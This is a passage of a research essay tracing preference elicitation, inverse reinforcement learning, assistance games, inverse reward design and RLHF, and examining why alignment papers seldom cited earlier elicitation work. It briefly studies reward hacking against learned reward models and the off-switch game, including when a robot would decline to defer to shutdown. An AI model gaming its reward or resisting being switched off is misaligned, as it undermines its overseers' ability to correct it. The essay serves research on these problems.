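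Worst-case planning has also become a response to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score on an imperfect measure without doing what people wanted. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) names minimax regret as a promising next step for cases where designers don't know how closely the measure tracks the true reward. A similar problem arises with language models. Developers commonly train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If this goes on too long, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) applied a regret criterion to this kind of training in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

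Wang and colleagues assume that for each prompt, the true rewards differ from the learned scores by at most δ in total. If the language model gives answer i with probability πᵢ, and the reward model scores it r̂ᵢ, the largest possible regret is

δ + max (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πᵢ r̂ᵢ

with the maximum over all answers i. This formula replaces the adversary's slow search. It is so simple because each prompt is a single decision with no later states, and because the worst case can put the whole error on one answer.

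Suppose two possible answers have scores of 1.0 and 0.8, and δ is 0.5. Ordinary training pushes the model towards always giving the first answer, which could be worse than the second by 0.3. Giving the first answer 70 percent of the time minimises the maximum regret, at 0.21. Maximising the worst-case value instead would mean giving each answer half the time, as if the scores contained no information about which was better.

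A language model has too many possible answers to list, so Wang and colleagues estimate the maximum from a sample and add the correction to the reward during training. They measured the results with a separate "gold" score that stands in for true quality. Their method peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, a standard training algorithm. The method based on worst-case value reached 0.79, lower than the 1.20 for PPO, another standard algorithm with no protection against errors in the reward model.

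The guarantee depends on δ, which the developers have to set. In Regan and Boutilier's interviews, the user's answers set the limits on the rewards, and the program could ask another question wherever those limits were too wide. Wang and colleagues' method takes the human comparisons as given and hedges against the remaining uncertainty.

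## From inferring utilities to assistance games

A program can learn about someone's utilities without asking or hedging, by watching what she does. Take the party host again, with a 0.4 chance of rain. Suppose a program knows all her utilities except x, the value she puts on a rainy party indoors. The garden has an expected utility of 0.60, and a sunny party indoors is worth 0.57 to her. She holds the party indoors. If she maximises expected utility, then

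0.4x + 0.6 × 0.57 ≥ 0.60

so x is at least 0.645. A yes to a bound query about 0.645 would have given the program the same information. A footnote in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* makes the general point that any interaction with a user can provide noisy information about her utilities. But the program has no control over the threshold here, which depends on the weather and on her other utilities. If 0.8 would have been a more useful threshold, it can only wait for a different forecast.

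### Many rewards for one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning applies this idea to Markov decision processes. The program knows the states, actions and transition probabilities, observes someone's behaviour, and looks for a reward function that explains it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the set of all reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. This set is large. It even includes a reward of zero everywhere, as Mario Martin notes in lecture slides on the method, because every policy is then equally good. The host's scale rules this out by fixing her best outcome at 1 and her worst at 0, but behaviour alone does not fix these values.

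Ng and Russell chose the function in the set that gives the observed policy the largest advantage over its alternatives. For the host, this means x = 1, where the advantage of staying indoors over the garden is greatest.

A year later, *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior* (Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit, 2001) used observed choices to narrow a prior over utility functions. *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing* (Hansen, Lok and Poulsen, 2005) explains that a rational person's choice must have at least as high an expected utility as each alternative in the decision tree, so each comparison constrains the utility function with a linear inequality like the one above. If the prior for x is uniform between 0 and 1, the host's choice leaves a uniform distribution between 0.645 and 1, with a mean of 0.82.

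The two approaches can lead to different predictions. If the chance of rain falls to 0.33, the host should stay in only if x is above 0.873. A program that has fixed x at 1 predicts that she will stay in, while a program that uses the distribution over x gives this a probability of only 36 percent.

Hansen and colleagues ran into two difficulties with inequalities. First, the value of an early choice depends on what the person would do later, including in situations that nobody has observed. Their earlier method loosened the inequalities to avoid excluding the true utility function. Their newer methods instead guessed the missing decisions from the observed ones, and learned faster and more accurately in their experiments. Second, a person's choices can be inconsistent. If the host stays in one week and uses the garden the next, with the same forecast, only x = 0.645 fits both choices. Otherwise,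 her preferences have changed or she has made a mistake.

### Allowing for imperfect choices

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the inequalities with probabilities. In their model, someone with reward function R takes action a in state s with a probability that rises with the action's value:

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α · Q(s, a, R))

Here Q is the value of taking the action and then behaving optimally, and α sets how reliable the program assumes the person's choices to be. With α = 20, the probability that the host stays in is 0.885 if x is 0.9 and 0.239 if x is 0.5. Seeing her stay in multiplies the odds of 0.9 against 0.5 by about 3.7, but doesn't rule out 0.5.

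They also proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of their approach. When the observed policy is optimal and completely known, the algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards close to zero, and discards the rest of the distribution. Ramachandran and Amir point out that such distributions often have several peaks, so the highest one may not be representative.

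To act on the whole distribution, the program finds the best policy for the average reward function. This policy provably minimises the expected loss, for the same reason that the prenatal program could replace each unknown utility with its mean. The method therefore also has the problem of scale that Boutilier identified. The uniform prior gives every state's reward the same range, but the possible reward functions can still have different best and worst outcomes.

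Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, explicitly joined the two fields. They treated the observed person as a decision maker whose preferences the program must elicit, and put a joint prior on the person's reward function and policy. Their program estimates both what the person wants and how reliably she chooses good actions, so it can do better than the person it learned from. If she usually takes the better of two actions but sometimes slips, the program can infer which one she prefers and take it every time.

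In tests on random MDPs and mazes, averaged over 100 runs, their simpler algorithm consistently outperformed the demonstrator, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. Ng and Russell's method and two others generally did not. The test favoured the algorithm because the simulated demonstrators made the kind of random errors it assumed. A real person may repeat the same error because of a false belief, and the algorithm could wrongly infer a preference from it.

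Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis did not address how to choose questions, since an observer may have no influence over the environment, but they considered active elicitation a promising next step. Their program makes good use of the evidence it receives, but it doesn't seek evidence, as the elicitation programs were mainly meant to do.

### A game with a shared reward

In all these models, people behave as if nobody were learning from them. Hansen and colleagues assumed this deliberately. Citing Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit, they warned that if the observed agent used a similar learning algorithm, it and the observer could end up in an endless cycle of predicting each other.

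Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the person take the learner into account and gave both the same goal. Researchers now call models of this kind assistance games. The 2016 version consists of:

- a set of states S
- a set of actions for the person, Aᴴ, and another for the machine, Aᴿ
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), which depend on both actions
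- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)
- a probability distribution P₀(s₀, θ) over the starting state and the parameter
- a discount factor γ

The game starts with a random draw of the initial state s₀ and the reward parameters θ. Both players know the distribution θ was drawn from, but only the person observes θ. At each step, both see the state, choose their actions, receive the same reward R, and see what the other did. A solution is a pair of policies that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. Because the machine shares the person's reward, a robot that sees its owner wants coffee learns to fetch it for her instead of learning to want coffee itself.

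In their example, a person first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples, and the machine assumes that she considers only what is best for her in the first round.

| She makes | Value of her items | The machine then makes | Total value |
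|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 51.00 |

If she makes two staples, the better choice in isolation, the machine concludes that θ is below 0.5 and acts on the average, 0.25. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 but shows the machine that she cares about both, and gains about 4 overall. In the optimal solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, so ordinary expert behaviour isn't always the best way to teach. Only 11 percent of possible users fall in that range, though, so the average total rises only from 69 to about 69.27.

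Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. An expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, while a demonstrator meant to teach also visited other rewarding places. The robot did significantly better when it learned from the teaching demonstration. An algorithm played the person in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would teach this way.

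Games in which two players have different information are usually extremely hard to solve. In this game, θ is the only private information, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could convert it into a POMDP with a single planner that chooses the machine's action and a rule for what the person would do under each θ. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of values of θ. With three actions and ten values, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the person has full information. Their method also allows for people who aren't perfectly rational.

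The single planner is a mathematical device, because nobody can program a person to follow her part of the solution. A machine that is uncertain about θ also has a reason to let a person switch it off, because her reaching for the switch is evidence that its plan is bad for her.

### The written reward as evidence

Designers often write a robot's reward function themselves, and they make mistakes. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the written function, which they call the proxy, as evidence about the intended one. The robot infers a distribution over the true reward function from the proxy, the training environment the designer had in mind, the other functions she could have written, and how robots behave when given each function.

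Rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps on grass. If w* stands for the true weights and φ̃ for the average features of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training, the probability of the designer writing that proxy is

P(proxy | w*) ∝ exp(β · w*·φ̃)

The designer is more likely to choose a proxy the better the behaviour it produces in training is by the true reward, and β measures how good she is at choosing. One approximation computes what the proxy would make the robot do in training, treats that behaviour as β demonstrations, and applies inverse reinforcement learning to them.

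In their main example, the designer expects dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava. The training environment has no lava, so φ̃ contains none, and the proxy is equally probable whatever the true weight on lava. The robot's distribution over that weight therefore stays the same as its prior.

The robot's next action depends on its decision rule. Suppose the weight, w, is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10, and the designer's proxy sets it to 0. The direct route crosses two squares of lava, and a detour lowers utility by 3.

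| Decision rule | Direct route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward according to the proxy | 0 | −3 | direct |
| Average reward | 0 | −3 | direct |
| Maximum regret | 17 | 23 | direct |
| Worst-case reward | −20 | −3 | detour |

The inference alone doesn't keep this robot out of the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept it out by using maximin over a sample of reward functions. They acknowledge that such a robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if nobody had told it about gold. Minimax regret also counts the potential loss from missing gold, and here that sends the robot across the lava.

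Maximin's choice also depends on the zero point. If the robot measures every reward relative to the direct route, that route scores 0 whatever the weight, while the detour scores −3 − 2w, or −23 at worst, so the robot crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and tried several reference points. The average features from training worked best in their tests, probably because the new maps were similar to the training maps.

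In the experiments, the training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps included 5 percent lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that treated the proxy as the true reward. This held even when the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 raw readings from which the designer had fitted a reward for the familiar terrain. The task was much harder for all methods when the reward was based on the output of a terrain classifier, which could misclassify lava as the target.

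Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be important. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) pursued this idea with a program that chooses questions to narrow the distribution over rewards. The method requires only that the program can do approximate Bayesian inference over the possible true rewards, so those rewards need not be weighted sums of features.

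### Comparison with the interview of 2002

Much of this was already present in Boutilier's POMDP.

| | Boutilier's POMDP | Assistance game | Inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is hidden | the user's utility function | the reward parameter θ | the intended reward function |
| Who acts | the program asks and decides; the user only answers | person and machine | the designer writes a reward, then the robot acts |
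| What counts as an answer | a reply to a question | anything the person does | the proxy, given the training environment |
| Can the person teach? | no | yes | not deliberately |
| Can the person err? | yes, at a fixed rate | not in the optimal solution, but later versions allow it | yes, depending on β |

All three models have a hidden objective that stays fixed, a prior over it, and Bayesian updating. Boutilier's program already allowed for wrong answers and planned the whole interaction. Fixing the person's policy in an assistance game turns the machine's problem into a POMDP much like Boutilier's, with that policy in place of the probabilities of each answer.

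The main addition in 2016 was to make the person's policy part of the solution. She can then choose her actions for what they will teach the machine, and the reward function determines how much reward is lost by teaching, like the 0.02 in the office example. Boutilier had to set the penalty for each question separately from the reward. The person also has a reason to reveal her preferences, unlike the user in the game with a seller that Boutilier suggested, who has a reason to hide them.

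Assistance games also combined learning with acting. Boutilier's interview ends with a decision, whereas the machine in an assistance game can act, see how the person responds, and adjust. Inverse reward design added the idea that a statement about rewards must be interpreted in the context it was written for. An answer to a standard gamble isn't tied to a context in this way, because it applies to an outcome wherever that outcome occurs.

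None of the three models can recover if the prior excludes the truth. Suppose a user in Boutilier's lake example loves towns 1 and 4, but the program assumes that her two towns are neighbours. The program asks about towns 6, 4 and 3, gets the answers no, yes and no, and infers that she loves 4 and 5. It buys her a ticket that it values at 0.95 but that is worth only 0.5 to her. If it had asked nothing, it would have bought the safe ticket, worth 0.75. If it also asked about town 5, she would say no, and it would have to treat at least one of her truthful answers as a mistake.

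Teaching the machine doesn't solve this. Someone with no room for more office supplies can't convey that in the paperclip game, because every θ between 0 and 1 implies that more supplies are good. Whatever she does, the machine will make at least 90 items. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar warning about inverse reward design. If the robot described terrain by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would come close to the true reward.

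### Larger games and attitudes to risk

Early assistance games were small enough to solve on a grid or by hand. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build structures in the video game Minecraft, a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant plans using a neural network's predictions of the person's actions and the rewards. In a study with human participants, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

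Other recent work has questioned the assumption that people maximise expected reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of someone who can take €50 for sure or gamble on €150. She might take the €50 if her wallet is empty but gamble if she has €1,000. Suppose the gamble pays off half the time. If she simply adds up rewards, the first choice implies that €150 is worth at most twice as much to her as €50, and the second implies that it is worth at least twice as much. Both hold only if it is worth exactly twice as much, which would make her indifferent each time.

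Their model explains the choices by applying a utility function U to the total reward:

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

where H is the number of steps. One of Houlding's logarithmic functions, log(r + 10), fits both choices. The best action can now depend on how much the person has already earned, which standard inverse reinforcement learning doesn't allow for. Lazzati and Metelli assume that the program knows the rewards and only has to learn U. In a world without chance, her behaviour would reveal nothing about U, because any increasing function would lead her to the same choices.

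Even with chance involved, many utility functions usually fit the observed behavior. Lazzati and Metelli prove that some of them can give wrong predictions when the transition probabilities or rewards change. They recommend observing the same person in several environments. For example, seeing the party host stay in when the chance of rain is 0.4 gives only a lower limit of 0.645 for x, but seeing her use the garden when the chance is 0.33 adds an upper limit of 0.873.

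## Why alignment research seldom built on the earlier work

The 2016 paper on the assistance game does not cite Boutilier's 2002 paper on preference elicitation, even though the two have much in common. Other early alignment papers on learning what people want don't cite it either.

### What six alignment papers cite

Six papers from 2016 to 2018 give a rough idea of who was reading whom. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, examined when a robot would let a person switch it off. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, described training neural networks on people's comparisons of video clips. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike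 and colleagues, proposed learned reward functions as a general approach to alignment. The other two introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and inverse reward design.

| Paper | Cites Chajewska, Boutilier or Regan? | Cites Ng and Russell (2000)? |
|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | no | yes |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Boutilier, on a different subject | yes |
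| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on the off switch | no | no |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on inverse reward design | no | yes |
| Christiano and colleagues | no | yes |
| *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* | no | yes |

The only citation is to a 1999 paper by Boutilier on how several agents can coordinate when more than one joint plan is best, a topic unrelated to elicitation.

The six papers are not independent cases. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell wrote three of them (one with Smitha Milli), and the other three share authors too. Conference papers also have little room for history. Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) and the fourth edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig have more room, and may give the older work more credit.

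The off-switch paper comes closest to the older work without citing it. A robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Being off is worth 0 and the plan is worth U, which the robot doesn't know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person chooses rationally, waiting is better than the best alternative by

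Δ = min{ P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] }

The patient can have a safe treatment worth 0.6 or a second one whose utility could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the safe treatment counts as "off", U lies between −0.6 and 0.4, and Δ is the smaller of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The prenatal program's formula gives the same 0.08 for asking her whether the second treatment is better.

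Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their result is analogous to the standard theorem that information never has negative expected value. They also write that much AI research leaves out uncertainty about utility because an agent that can't learn more about its rewards may as well use their average. By 2000, Chajewska and colleagues had already dropped the assumption that the agent can't learn more.

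One difference is that the prenatal program can disregard an answer it doesn't trust, while a robot that waits has to accept the person's decision. If she chose wrongly 40 percent of the time, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 0.08 − 0.4 × 0.18 = −0.024, and the robot would do better to switch itself off than to leave the choice to her.

### Asking permission by minimax regret

At least one group built directly on the older work. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider a robot that has to turn off a switch across a building, a setting inspired by *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The robot's owner hasn't said whether it may dirty a carpet, move boxes that might hold something fragile, or open certain doors.

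The robot treats everything its owner hasn't mentioned as forbidden. It finds the best permitted policy with a linear program over occupancy frequencies, much like Regan and Boutilier's, and sets the frequency to zero in every state where something forbidden has changed. It then works out which permissions could matter:

1. If everything were allowed, the quickest route would cross the carpet, so the carpet matters.
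2. If the carpet were forbidden, the robot would move box 1 and open door 2, so both of these matter.
3. If box 1 were forbidden too, it would move box 2 instead.
4. If all of these except door 2 were forbidden, it would walk round the boxes and open door 2.

The program never asks about box 3 or door 3, because no combination of answers would make it move that box or open that door. The four routes correspond to the nondominated policies in Regan and Boutilier's algorithm, since each is best for some set of permissions. In this example, the program could skip 11 of the 16 subsets of the four relevant features.

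Zhang and colleagues choose questions by minimax regret, which they define "in a similar way to" Regan and Boutilier's 2010 paper, but they measure the regret of a question instead of a policy. A question's regret is the value the robot loses by asking it when another question of the same size would have led to a better route.

Suppose the owner has already allowed the robot to open door 2. The carpet route is worth 10, the route past box 1 is worth 8, the route past box 2 is worth 7, and walking round all the boxes is worth 5. The robot may ask about one thing.

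| Question about | Worst case | Value after this question | Value after the best question | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | only box 1 is allowed | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Box 1 | only the carpet is allowed | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Box 2 | only the carpet is allowed | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The robot asks about the carpet. If it could ask about two things, it would ask about the carpet and box 1, and its maximum regret would be 2.

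The rule still doesn't use probabilities. If 1% of owners tolerate a dirty carpet and 50% let the robot move box 1, asking about the carpet gains 0.05 on average and asking about box 1 gains 1.5. The method does avoid the problem of scale, because every case has the same known reward function and only the permissions vary, so all the losses are in the same units.

Zhang and colleagues report that their algorithm was faster than a more exhaustive search and found better questions than the best known heuristic. In a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the robot starts with no route known to be safe. It tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible on average.

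Alignment researchers noticed this work. Singh (2017) presented it, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, at a workshop called Aligned Artificial Intelligence. Leike and colleagues cite it in their paper on reward modelling, Krakovna (2019) listed it in a talk on side effects, and *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) discusses it as a way of constraining an agent's actions. Regan and Boutilier's ideas thus reached alignment research indirectly, and mostly in work on side effects.

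### Asking designers to compare reward functions

*Active Inverse Reward Design*, by Sören Mindermann, Rohin Shah and colleagues, resembles the older elicitation programs but cites none of the three authors. In its example, Alice is designing an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward function until the assistant picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop, from a test list. But she forgets to penalise overnight flights, because none of the assistant's mistakes drew her attention to them. On a new list, the assistant buys an overnight flight she doesn't want.

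Inverse reward design can't correct this, because her final reward function only shows that the nonstop flight was the best on the list. In the active version, she chooses between two reward functions that both ignore layovers. One would make the assistant buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but she would rather pay $2 more than fly overnight, and the program learns about the missing penalty from her choice.

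The program picks the question with the highest expected information about the true reward r:

information = H(answer) − E[H(answer | r)]

H is entropy, and the second term is how unpredictable the answer would still be if the program knew r. Suppose Alice would choose between two reward functions by tossing a coin, whatever her true preferences. Both terms are then one bit, so they cancel and the question has no value.

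Mindermann and colleagues credit this criterion to a 2011 machine-learning paper by Neil Houlsby and colleagues. It resembles the entropy method that Abbas had proposed for utilities in 2004, and it also rewards information that might never affect a decision. That is easier to justify here than in the prenatal program, where the patient's decision was known exactly, because Alice's assistant will have to choose from lists that nobody has seen yet.

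They tested the method on a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a grid with 20 hot or cold objects to approach or avoid. The program started with a million equally likely reward functions, asked 20 questions, and then acted in 100 new environments. Its regret was much lower than with ordinary inverse reward design or randomly chosen questions. In a smaller test, even random questions beat ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, if each question offered only a few options. All these tests used simulated designers, who made errors at exactly the rate the program assumed.

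In some of Mindermann and colleagues' questions, the designer sets one or two weights and the program fixes the rest, so that she can judge her answer by the behaviour it produces without having to know a "true" weight. Braziunas and Boutilier had used a similar method in their questions about hire cars.

The biggest difference from the Stanford work is the prior. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up by other researchers, explains that the method starts from a uniform distribution "as we don't know anything about it". Chajewska and Koller could learn their prior from interviews with earlier patients.

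### Uncertainty in learned reward models

Christiano and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. Their system learned Atari games and simulated robot movements from people who watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network r̂ assigns a reward to every moment of a clip, and the model predicts that a person will prefer clip 1 with probability

P(1 preferred) = exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) / [exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) + exp(Σ r̂ over clip 2)]

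The system also assumes that one answer in ten is random. With 700 comparisons, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight robotics tasks. It taught a simulated robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues describe their set-up as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the person can only state preferences. That restriction makes it much like Boutilier's interview.

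To choose comparisons, the system trains three networks on different samples of the answers so far. It draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and shows people the ones on which the networks disagree most. Suppose the networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that a person will prefer the first clip of one pair, and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 for another pair. The system asks about the first pair. If all three gave 0.5, it would leave the pair out, because the networks agree that it's a toss-up. But the system chooses pairs without estimating how useful the answers will be. If the first pair shows a robot falling over in two different ways, and the robot is about to learn not to fall, the answer won't be useful.

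Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation and found that in some tasks it did worse than asking at random. They write that one would ideally choose questions by the expected value of information, but leave this to future work. They cite a 2012 paper by Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag for this idea, and also name it as a model for their basic approach. Akrour and colleagues had adapted their rule for choosing comparisons from Viappiani and Boutilier's work on shortlists that serve as questions. Modern training on human feedback therefore descends partly from the elicitation programs, but it did not keep the rule for choosing questions.

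The system also averages over possible reward functions, so the problem that Boutilier described in 2003 applies to it. It rescales each network's rewards to the same average and standard deviation, then takes the mean of the three networks. This scaling is reasonable but arbitrary, and a different one can change which clip ranks higher. Suppose two networks are each scaled to run from 0 to 1. One scores clip A higher than clip B by 1, and the other scores B higher than A by 0.9, so A is better on average. If the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.39, dividing by them changes the gaps to 2 and 2.3, and B is better on average.

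*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey of such methods, describes choosing the most informative comparison as an important research challenge closely related to preference elicitation, but the paper it cites for this is from 2018.

Later research has given further reasons to represent uncertainty about the user's utility. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a robot that estimates a person's utilities with a machine-learning model. If the person isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only when the model represents uncertainty about her utilities, and even then it may not. The paper raises the question of whether knowledge of human utility could be used to design priors that favour deferring to people.

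Chajewska and Koller's method of learning a prior from interviews might help, but it aims for an accurate prior, which could favour either deferring or not deferring. In the 2016 off-switch paper, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many possible actions.

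Newer work has also returned to older tools for handling this uncertainty. Wang, Liu and Blanchet's 2026 method uses a regret criterion to hedge against errors in a reward model. The two groups that in 2026 had language models choose questions by the value of information cite Howard but not Chajewska and colleagues.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Authors rarely say why they did not cite something, so any explanation for the missing citations is partly conjecture. But the citation record can provide evidence for or against each likely explanation.

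The best-documented explanation is that the idea came to alignment through inverse reinforcement learning. If so, we would expect alignment papers to cite that literature where they might have cited work on elicitation. Five of the six cite Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, and the sixth builds on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Russell co-wrote the 2000 paper and also helped develop the assistance game. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a blog post for general readers, also introduces assistance games through inverse reinforcement learning.

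This explains where the authors started, but not why they didn't look further. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis published a paper in 2011 with both "preference elicitation" and "inverse reinforcement learning" in its title, but none of the six cites it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did look beyond inverse reinforcement learning. They discuss a 2014 paper by Alan Fern and colleagues on digital assistants that infer a user's goal, as well as economists' work on employers and employees.

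Another plausible reason is that the older methods could not cope with deep learning. Christiano and colleagues say that their main contribution over all earlier work is to scale human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, and they stress that their Atari tasks have no hand-designed features. Regan and Boutilier's exact algorithms, by contrast, were already slow with eight unknowns in the reward function. Their suggestion to save time by calculating minimax regret only once every few questions wouldn't have made the methods work for a neural network.

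Questions had also become much cheaper. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and Christiano and colleagues put the cost of 5,000 comparisons at about $36, compared with about $25 for computing. Halving the number of questions would have saved about $18. The prenatal program's questions were far more burdensome, so choosing them carefully mattered much more.

Scale is not the whole explanation, because the older methods would have suited two alignment papers with small models, and neither paper mentions those methods. The paperclip game has a single unknown number, and the lava experiments took place on small grids.

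The older programs' task was also easier in some ways, since they advised one cooperative person about a fixed list of outcomes. Alignment researchers may have thought this too far from their own problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists difficulties such as combining many people's preferences and handling preferences that change or are harmful to others. None of these arose in the prenatal program, because it took one patient's preferences as given.

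This would explain why Zhang and colleagues found the older work useful, since their robot has one cooperative owner and a list of features to ask about. But cooperative inverse reinforcement learning also assumes a cooperative person, and inverse reward design also assumes a fixed list of features, so there was no obvious reason to think the older work irrelevant to either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* traces the preference-based approach to rational choice theory and statistical decision theory. The elicitation programs came from the same tradition, so the two fields could have arrived at similar models without one copying the other.

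Part of the reason may be social, since early writers on AI risk often published outside the conferences where Boutilier and Koller presented their work. Those writers worried that a powerful system would resist correction. "The Off-Switch Game" opens with Alan Turing's 1951 remark about keeping machines subservient by turning off the power, and it responds to safety researchers' earlier papers on shutdown. Some alignment writers still think that uncertainty about utility doesn't help with their main worry, which is whether training gives a system the intended objective at all.

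But this explanation can't apply to Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook and belonged to the same research community as Boutilier. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also drew on neighbouring fields. Its 170 references include operations research papers on MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities, but not Regan and Boutilier's work on uncertain rewards.

Alignment researchers also seem to have overlooked work from their own circle. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Bill Hibbard argues that a 2012 paper of his anticipated ideas in Russell's book. The paper had won a prize for AI safety research from the institute now called MIRI, but by his account it was largely forgotten. Hibbard is not a neutral judge of his own work's influence.

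Another guess is that the older work had nobody to promote it, because Boutilier's group had turned to recommender systems. Viappiani and Boutilier did write about sets of products to recommend, and Vendrov, Lu and colleagues about very large catalogues. But there is no direct evidence that this change of topic affected what alignment researchers read, and Zhang and colleagues at the University of Michigan found Regan and Boutilier's work anyway.

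Finally, alignment researchers may have distrusted the prior. A program that starts with a prior over utilities assumes that the prior includes the true utility, which pessimists about alignment doubt. In the off-switch game, the robot's reason to wait disappears as its uncertainty shrinks. If it became certain that U lay between 0.1 and 0.4, its expected gain from waiting would be zero, even if U were really −5. Critics of assistance games call a version of this problem "fully updated deference", because a robot has no reason left to defer once it has learned all it can.

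This explains why some people reject the whole approach, but not why the six papers leave out the earlier version of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rely on priors themselves, and suggest that a designer could get one from market research on customers, which is close to what Chajewska and Koller did with patients. People who distrust priors should also have found minimax regret more attractive, because it doesn't need one, but of the alignment papers discussed here, only Zhang and colleagues' uses it to choose questions.

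### Did it matter?

Alignment researchers arguably lost something by seldom building on the earlier work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to discover for themselves, in an appendix on inverse reward design, that worst-case planning depends on an arbitrary zero point. Boutilier had published the related problem with averages 14 years earlier. Christiano and colleagues left the value of information to future work, although Chajewska and colleagues had used it in 2000. The older papers also had well-developed rules for when to stop asking questions, such as a threshold on expected loss or a guaranteed limit on regret. Christiano and colleagues had no such rule and fixed the number of comparisons in advance, at 700 or 5,500.

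The argument against building on the earlier work is that its results often wouldn't have carried over. For instance, Viappiani and Boutilier's theorem about shortlists assumes that the user wants one of the items on offer, but a person comparing two-second clips of a robot doesn't want to keep either one. The most important advances in the later papers were also new. Boutilier's model didn't allow for a person who deliberately teaches the machine, and none of the elicitation programs could have learned to judge a backflip from video.

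By seldom building on the earlier work, alignment research probably lost little in deep learning and more in the small theoretical models, where the older results applied almost directly. The loss may grow as language models ask questions of ordinary users, who are not paid to answer and soon lose patience. Systems then need to limit their questions again, as they did in the clinic.
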